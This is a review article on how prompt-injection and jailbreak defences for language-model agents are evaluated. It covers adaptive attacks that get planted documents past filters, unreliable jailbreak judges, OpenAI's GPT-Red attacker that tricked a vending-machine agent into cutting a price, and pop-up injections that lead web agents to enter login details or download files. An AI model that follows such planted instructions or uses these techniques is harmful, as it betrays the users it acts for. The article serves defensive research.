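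A published attack succeeded 79% of the time without the defence and 1% with it. The researchers then changed only the formatting of the planted documents. All 500 reformatted documents they tested got past the first layer, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% for the same attack on an undefended system. The other two layers didn't make up for the first layer's failure, because they worked from the same planted documents. The three models could agree almost unanimously on the attacker's answer.

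### What does unlimited effort show?

*The Attacker Moves Second* assumes an attacker with ample computing power, because the researchers wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much computation it takes to beat. They accept that a defence can rest on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but not if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. A successful attack under this assumption proves that working attacks exist and that current methods can find them, but it doesn't show how often a particular attacker would succeed.

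Successful search attacks needed few queries, with a median between 13 and 110 depending on the combination of model and defence. But the search program had access to the agent's output and, when the defence was a filter, its confidence score. An outsider who plants text on a web page sees neither, unless they can run the same agent and defence themselves.

In the contest records for one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 0.4% succeeded with MELON running. If every submission had the same independent chance, an attacker would need six tries for a 50% chance of success without MELON and 173 with it. An attacker who can practise in private will make 173 tries, so it is fair to call MELON broken in that case, but an attacker who gets only one try would succeed far less often.

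These rates are rough because they depend on who took part and how hard they tried. With Spotlighting, the attack success rate on another Gemini model rose from 28.8% to 43.7%, but the defence seems unlikely to have made the model that much more vulnerable.

The researchers also left out defences in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Planted instructions can't change a plan that already exists, so most attacks in this test would have failed automatically. Such defences suit only tasks that an agent can plan in advance, but the poor results of the twelve defences tested are no evidence against them.

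### Is the problem too vague to solve?

Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacking and defending language models isn't making progress, because the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. They are harder to define because inputs are unlimited and there is no test for harm. This also makes them harder to solve, since a certified defence needs a precise set of inputs and a precise property to prove.

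Attack programs are also weaker on text than on images. The gradient is a poor guide because a word can only be replaced with another word, not changed by a small amount like a pixel. One well-known gradient attack uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to find a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). It also aims at a stand-in for harm, such as getting the model to begin its reply by agreeing. When such an attack fails, a tester learns little about whether a person could succeed.

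The paper also presents opposing views. Some people think slower progress is natural because the field is finally working on real security instead of a toy problem. Others think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than errors on images, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions so that no single answer breaks the rule.

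A third group expects companies to manage with layers of filters and some secrecy. Rando and colleagues agree that this has protected users, but worry that it also keeps outsiders from testing the systems properly. They accept that newer models may resist the average attack better, but argue that the worst case has barely improved.

The last answer is hard to check because nobody can reliably measure the worst case. That supports their complaint about evaluation, but it also means they can't show that there has been no progress.

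### Who decides whether a reply is harmful?

Most researchers now let another language model judge the replies. Rando and colleagues list several problems with this. Many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as harmful, and attackers can fool judges as they fool other models. A defence that uses a filter similar to the judge can get a near-perfect score because both miss the same harmful replies.

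*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) measured how much judges differ. Given 100 harmful replies, a classifier built for this task would find about 97 and wrongly flag about 19 harmless ones. Three general-purpose language models would find between 6 and 65. The same attack could therefore look very successful or almost useless, depending on the judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with 6,642 human labels. The researchers attacked four models, kept the replies that one judge had flagged as harmful, and had people check them. People considered 1,437 of these (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but its other figures fit this reading.) On a balanced selection, four other judges did little better than chance.

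The sample left out everything the first judge had passed, including the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so the result doesn't mean judges are right only half the time in general. But an attack success rate counts the replies flagged as harmful, so errors among them matter a great deal.

Attacks that make many attempts are especially likely to benefit from these errors. One attack, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 variations of a request and succeeds if the judge flags any of the replies. Suppose the model never gives a harmful reply, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. The chance of at least one false success is then

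1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes correcting the reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision (the share of flagged replies that really are harmful). In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least successful. The correction removes false successes but doesn't account for harmful replies that the judge missed. The researchers also picked out 41 requests on which judges agree better with people. Using only these requests raised average accuracy to 70%, which is still low for a measuring instrument.

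### Making the problem measurable

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) agree with much of this diagnosis but are more hopeful about the remedy. They want researchers to split the problem into measurable parts, work on open models that don't change, and compare results on shared leaderboards.

Schwinn and colleagues give copyright as one example. Some benchmarks count reproducing protected text as a failure, but some developers never trained their models to avoid it. Such a model fails without any attack, so a single overall score mixes this design choice with weakness under attack. Schwinn and colleagues would therefore score each kind of harm separately.

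Testers can check an attack on an image classifier by removing the limit on how much it can change the image. This check doesn't work for language models, because automatic attacks on them already have no such limit and still often fail. Testers therefore can't tell from a failure whether the attack or the defence is responsible.

Rando and colleagues also recommend well-defined subproblems for scientific work, so the two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Both would still accept a messy demonstration when the aim is to warn people about a real danger. In response to the call for standards, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sets fixed rules for classifying and selecting attacks and provides a complete procedure that others can repeat.

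*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives another reply: success rates don't reflect that some queries take more computation than others. The paper instead counts the arithmetic operations an attack needs, on average, before half of the attempts succeed. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a gradient attack needed about 400 trillion operations, while ready-made disguises for a request needed 23 trillion.

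Attacking the larger model with gradients took 20 times the resources needed for a 0.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, but attacking it with the disguises took only 2.8 times as much. An attacker who can choose will use the disguises, so the 2.8-fold increase is the one that matters for security.

Even the more compute-intensive attack needed little computing time in this test. Ten steps on 200 requests took three to ten hours on one graphics card, or one to three minutes per request. The measure also leaves out human work, a serious gap because people are often the best attackers. It is most useful for comparing automatic attacks with one another.

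### OpenAI limits where the attacker can write

Some work published in 2026 puts limits back into the threat model. These limits specify which parts of the agent's surroundings the attacker controls and how much practice the attacker gets, rather than how far the text can be from an original.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. The model may alter either one tool response, such as a single search result or the body of an email, or a set of files without special privileges. It can't change files the target agent is meant to trust, such as the user's instructions. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original content, and it can test its attacks on the target a limited number of times. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks these rules.

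OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward when a valid attack worked, and the defenders earned one when they resisted and finished the user's task. In scenarios from a 2025 contest, GPT-Red then found working attacks more often than the human contestants. It also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

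OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked that model in the contest scenarios, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. On several harder collections of strong attacks and of tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time.

The 4% figure comes from a test that favoured GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against earlier models. GPT-Red could still query GPT-5.6 during the test, but an attacker that had trained against GPT-5.6 might do better. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the 2025 contest, but those attacks were a fixed list aimed at older models, and tests of that kind had misled earlier researchers.

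### Ten rounds against a web agent

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) limits practice more strictly. The attacker controls a pop-up on a web page and the page its button leads to. The pop-up looks like an ordinary notice, and the attacker wants the agent to enter login details, grant a permission or download a file.

A benchmark published in November 2026 tests agents on 360 attack pages based on ten websites. It has two versions of the attacker. The first uses a fixed pop-up and knows nothing about the defence. The second knows how the defence works, though not its weights, and gets ten rounds to improve the pop-up, with feedback after each. The benchmark records separately whether the agent reached the attacker's page, interacted with it and completed the harmful action.

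The researchers tested 11 defences for agents that read a page's code as well as its image, and ten for agents that see only the image. The adaptive attacks got the agent to complete the harmful action in 92% of runs on average for both types. But the fixed pop-ups already averaged 81% and 78%, because most of the defences hardly stopped anything. The ten rounds made the most difference against the few that had seemed to work:

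| Defence | Type of agent | Fixed pop-up | After up to ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Reads code and image | 16% | 81% |
| SnapGuard | Image only | 24% | 78% |
| In-context examples | Image only | 37% | 70% |
| DeAction | Image only | 61% | 88% |
| DeAction | Reads code and image | 70% | 74% |

DeAction, which checks each action against the user's request, appears modestly successful in the last row, but it also raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages with the same type of agent.

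Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their attack pages. It then stopped every fixed attack but raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77% for the other. They report no adaptive attack on the retrained detector, so its perfect score, like other scores against known attacks, doesn't show how well it would stop an attacker who adapts to it.

Both the agent and the program that improved the pop-ups were small models, with 8 billion parameters each. A stronger agent might resist more of these attacks, and a stronger attacker might find more effective ones.

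### What the limits gain and lose

Using the same pages, knowledge and ten rounds for each defence makes the tests equal and lets other researchers repeat them. OpenAI's limits also match a real situation, since someone who emails a stranger controls that email and little else.

The ten-round limit is harder to justify as a description of an attacker, who can practise for longer on a copy of a published defence. The attacker may not need access to the target at all, because pages optimised against one agent also worked on two others in 84–95% of runs, without further queries. The limit makes more sense as a way to keep comparisons fair, though a longer search could change the ranking.

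Limiting where the attacker can write can also exclude attacks that matter. A website's owner can plant text on many pages, and an agent may read several of them, but GPT-Red is allowed to alter only one tool response or set of files. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks spread over several turns, and jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues exclude changes to individual pixels, although small changes of this kind can make a model misread a picture. An agent could do well in both tests and still be misled by an altered photograph.
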